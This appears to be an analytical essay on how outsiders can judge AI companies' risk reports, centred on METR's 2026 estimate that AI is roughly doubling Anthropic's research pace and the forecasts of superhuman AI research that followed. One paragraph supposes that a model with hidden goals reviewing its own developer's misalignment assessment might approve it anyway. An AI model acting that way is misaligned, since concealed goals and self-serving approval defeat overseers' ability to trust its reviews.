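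Negotiating with the company before publication can improve the report but still leave readers with a flattering picture. Over several drafts of the 2025 review, the number of significant problems fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic fixed some and partly because it answered METR's questions in private. Readers who see only the final version can't tell how good the company's first attempt was. METR addressed this in 2026 by publishing both versions of its review and recommending the original.

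Reviews are also slow compared with the pace of model development. METR began its official review of the February report on March 6 and finished on April 27. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report's claims nor the review covered. The November review covered the models of July 15, nearly four months earlier. At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon of the best models would have doubled in that time.

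Very few people do this work. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the three reviewers of the misalignment section, also co-wrote the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*. METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps choose the company's board, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) commented on it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of several of his objections in the text without changing its conclusions. Anyone can find faults of that kind by reading a public report, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun an employee survey, whereas the outsiders who earned rewards for criticising *AI 2027* had its code.

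### AI systems as checkers

AI systems could partly make up for the shortage of reviewers, since they can read hundreds of pages in minutes. In May 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues tested this on 83 published scientific papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best system, OpenAI's o3, found about 21% of the errors, and only about 6% of the errors it reported matched the known ones. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had noticed. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures are a poor guide to what a checker could do now, but the method is still useful. A company could plant 20 errors in a copy of its risk report, such as a miscounted survey answer or a conclusion stronger than its evidence, and see how many the checker finds.

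The misalignment part of Anthropic's August report has a short section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Anthropic's own model is an awkward choice of reviewer there, because the question is whether models like it can be trusted. People can check any mistake Claude points out, but its approval gives them much less to check, and a model with hidden goals might approve the assessment too.

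Using several reviewers also gives an estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. If the two worked independently, the second found half of the first one's errors, so its 10 errors are probably about half of the total. The report would then contain about 20 errors, of which the two have found 16 and missed four. But two copies of the same AI system tend to notice the same things. If they found 12 and 10 errors with nine in common, the estimate would be about 13, all of them already found, even if both copies had missed many more. A company that wants to know what its reviewers have missed should therefore pair an AI system with a person or with a system from another developer.

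## What can a reader conclude when the main evidence is withheld?

Some reviewers see far more evidence than they are allowed to publish. METR used private data to assess how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It published its conclusions in November 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Within a week, forecasters had used those conclusions to move their dates for superhuman AI at least a year earlier.

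According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI usage for the work. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests. One of the most useful facts METR learned was when each model became available to most employees, because from then on a model can help build its successor, even if it is never released publicly.

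METR disclosed several facts that a sceptical reader would want to know. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

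### The evidence that readers can see

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

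The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other analysis choices, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so they are becoming worse at measuring the strongest models.

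Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The scores for unreleased models rule out that reading. Those scores appear on the published chart, but outsiders can't test the models.

### What the redactions cover

Besides the index, METR relied on key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It could not describe these publicly, but it listed them in a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. So even a reader with all the data might reach a different conclusion.

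Readers can use the table to run a crude removal test on evidence they can't see, by asking what would be left of each conclusion if only the published evidence counted.

- The doubling would keep the index behind it, with a range from almost no change to nearly threefold.
- METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but the compute figures are Anthropic's.
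- METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this.
- As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

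A critic who showed that the index was unreliable would therefore give readers good reason to doubt the doubling, but might not change METR's mind.

Readers still have some reasons to trust the conclusions. Anthropic could redact the evidence, but it let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely. METR's main conclusion was less comfortable for the company than its own August statement that the speed-up was "not yet" twofold. Mowshowitz also observed that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. But METR is one team working from one company's records, and nobody else can repeat the work.

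### From a doubling to 1.7

On November 10, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It estimated that METR's findings imply that AI alone is multiplying the pace of progress at Anthropic by 1.7.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, the factor due to AI depends on how the 80% is measured. On a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8 = 1.74. As a share of the extra pace, it is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the other causes would have produced a pace of 1.2 without AI, AI multiplied that by 2/1.2 = 1.67. The choice of method matters much less than the inputs. The last column below uses the logarithmic version.

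| Estimate of the total speed-up | Total | AI's part, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | 2 (1.3 to 3) | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.4) |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.3) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |

These ranges are based on exactly 80%, although METR called that figure substantially uncertain. If AI's share were 50%, a doubling would give a factor of 1.4.

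### Keeping only the futures that match

The 1.7 figure surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 or more in November 2026 was less than 4%.

They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure of 1.7 for the AI-driven speed-up in November 2026. Each future starts from its own random draw of parameters, so the speed-up varies between them. Before this filter, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029 at 50%. Among the futures that passed, the median SAR date was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most futures that match the November figure alone.

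The futures that passed the filter must also be plausible in other ways. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". Both can be true, since an AI could have good research taste without being able to work alone, but they are somewhat hard to reconcile.

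Filtering on 1.7 also treats METR's estimate as a fact. Suppose, to simplify, that the August model had given a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 and a 96% chance to a speed-up of 1.2. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a 95% interval, which METR did not claim, then an estimate like METR's is about eight times as likely when the true speed-up is 1.7 as when it is 1.2. This would raise the 4% to only 25%, so someone who fully trusted the August model should have concluded that METR's estimate was probably too high. The forecasters trusted METR over their own model. That is reasonable because many of the model's inputs were guesses, but the February date depends on that choice.

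They did not rely on the filtered model alone.

| Method | Main input | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | Recent rise in uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | An assumption that software progress can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
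| Automation of research tasks | A graph published by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own speed-up | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |

The last two rows don't depend on METR's speed-up figure, so deleting it would still leave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Those dates are earlier than Kokotajlo's August median, and neither method accounts for automation speeding up progress. But both methods rely on information from inside AI companies, and the forecasters warned that self-reports may be too optimistic.

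All of them now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They named METR's report as the biggest influence on the change. They said they had written quickly, might have made modelling errors, and could not say with any confidence why the August model had been wrong. Many others revised their forecasts after the same report, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. To the extent that they were all reacting to METR's report, their agreement does not add to the evidence.

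### The chain, link by link

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but became less comfortable with that position over the next two weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the forecast at several points. The table lists the steps from METR's data to superintelligence. TED-AI is the forecasters' term for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

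| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Public data, including scores for models that only Anthropic can test |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | METR's judgement, from public and private data |
| AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up | METR's judgement, from private data |
| AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7 | Arithmetic on the two judgements above |
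| The simulated futures that match 1.7 show what happens next | Assumption |
| A SAR will probably arrive in 2027 | The forecasters' judgement, from the filtered model and simpler trends |
| TED-AI has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028 | The forecasters' judgement, and an assumption that it follows a SAR quickly |

If Anthropic published everything METR saw, readers could check the first three links properly. The last three would still depend on assumptions and judgement.

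### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, and outsiders can ask whether such a large speedup is believable. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, worked through this reasoning the day after METR published.

Capabilities grow through both better software and more training compute. If compute stays on its old trend, software progress has to more than double in speed for overall progress to double. Cotra estimated that it has to speed up by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and used 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. In Kwa's model, software contributes fivefold growth a year and compute 2.6-fold, which implies that software progress has to speed up by a factor of 2.6.

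Software progress needs both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they must work about 4 to 9 times as fast to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raised the researchers' required speedup to perhaps 10 times, but called it very uncertain.

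She then noticed that Anthropic's staff were reporting a similar figure. In informal Slack polls, employees had used emoji reactions to show how much the latest model sped up their work. By October 2026 the reported figure was about 12. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its spring review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had already discounted a more formal staff survey.

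Cotra's estimate does not depend on the polls, because she calculated the 10 before comparing it with the 12. But the match makes the estimate more convincing, and Tadepalli's explainer had also used the polls to show that AI could account for the whole speed-up.

Tadepalli now thinks such figures can't be right, because if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. This assumes that a team's output rises with the square root of its size, so a sevenfold speed-up is worth 7² = 49 times as many researchers. By the same rule, the polls' figure of 12 implies that Anthropic would rather lose more than 99% of them.

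OpenAI had asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Losing 40% of a team is equivalent to working at √0.6, or 77%, of the old speed, so the better AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to calculate that this would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Cotra's simpler method, with Kwa's growth rates, gives 1.09.

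The comparison is imperfect. The OpenAI answers measure only what newer models add to GPT-5.2, which was already useful, and they come from another company, whose researchers may gain less from AI. But for the total uplift to reach seven, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to make researchers 5.4 times as fast, so the different baseline can explain part of the gap but probably not most of it. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by much.

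People asked about trading away colleagues may estimate no better than people choosing an emoji, but the question at least makes them consider what they would lose. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple invites large answers, and few people who say they are 12 times as productive would say they are 1,100% more productive.

Cotra and the AI Futures Project published before this critique, so neither was replying to it. Greenblatt had raised a similar concern earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic what question its staff survey posed and how long people spent answering, and suggests that the company say so if it doesn't find the survey very meaningful.

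### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas, so experiment compute has probably grown faster than before.

In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 if nothing else changes. On a log scale, that is 31% of a doubling, which leaves at most 69% for AI. METR's 80% for AI would therefore be too high, but AI would still be the main cause. Tadepalli expects the two causes to be roughly equal. Each would then need to contribute a factor of 1.41, which for experimental compute means about three times its trend level, if the same relationship holds that far.

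This is partly a dispute about definitions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused whatever the compute achieved. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, counts only acceleration plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute. METR may have seen figures that settle the question, but the summary of its data that Mowshowitz quotes mentions compute for training and not for experiments.

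Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, whose latest public models have largely caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, although its results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI assistance mattered most, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This evidence is weaker because Tadepalli accepts that a gap between internal models probably remains, and METR's estimate concerns only Anthropic.

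### From automated research to superintelligence

Tadepalli's first objection is that, even if we accept everything METR found, its evidence does not show whether an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else. METR studied how far AI is speeding up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often say that going from research to everything else needs data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but has not settled on a view.

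The objection is correct, but METR's evidence can still change the final probability. Suppose it raises two readers' estimates of the chance that a SAR arrives early enough in 2027 from 20% to 60%. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that TED-AI would follow before 2028 should raise their probability of TED-AI by then from 10% to 30%. A reader who thinks there is only a 5% chance should raise theirs from 1% to 3%. The two readers still disagree by a factor of ten, and the redacted material is unlikely to narrow that gap.

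Anthropic could help readers with the earlier links, without revealing how it trains its models, by asking its researchers what share of their colleagues they would give up to keep today's AI instead of the AI they had in early 2025. By Cotra's method, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 requires researchers to be at least 4.5 times as fast, which corresponds to giving up about 95% of the staff. A median answer near 95% would greatly weaken Tadepalli's objection to the polls, and one near 40% would suggest that METR's 80% is much too high.
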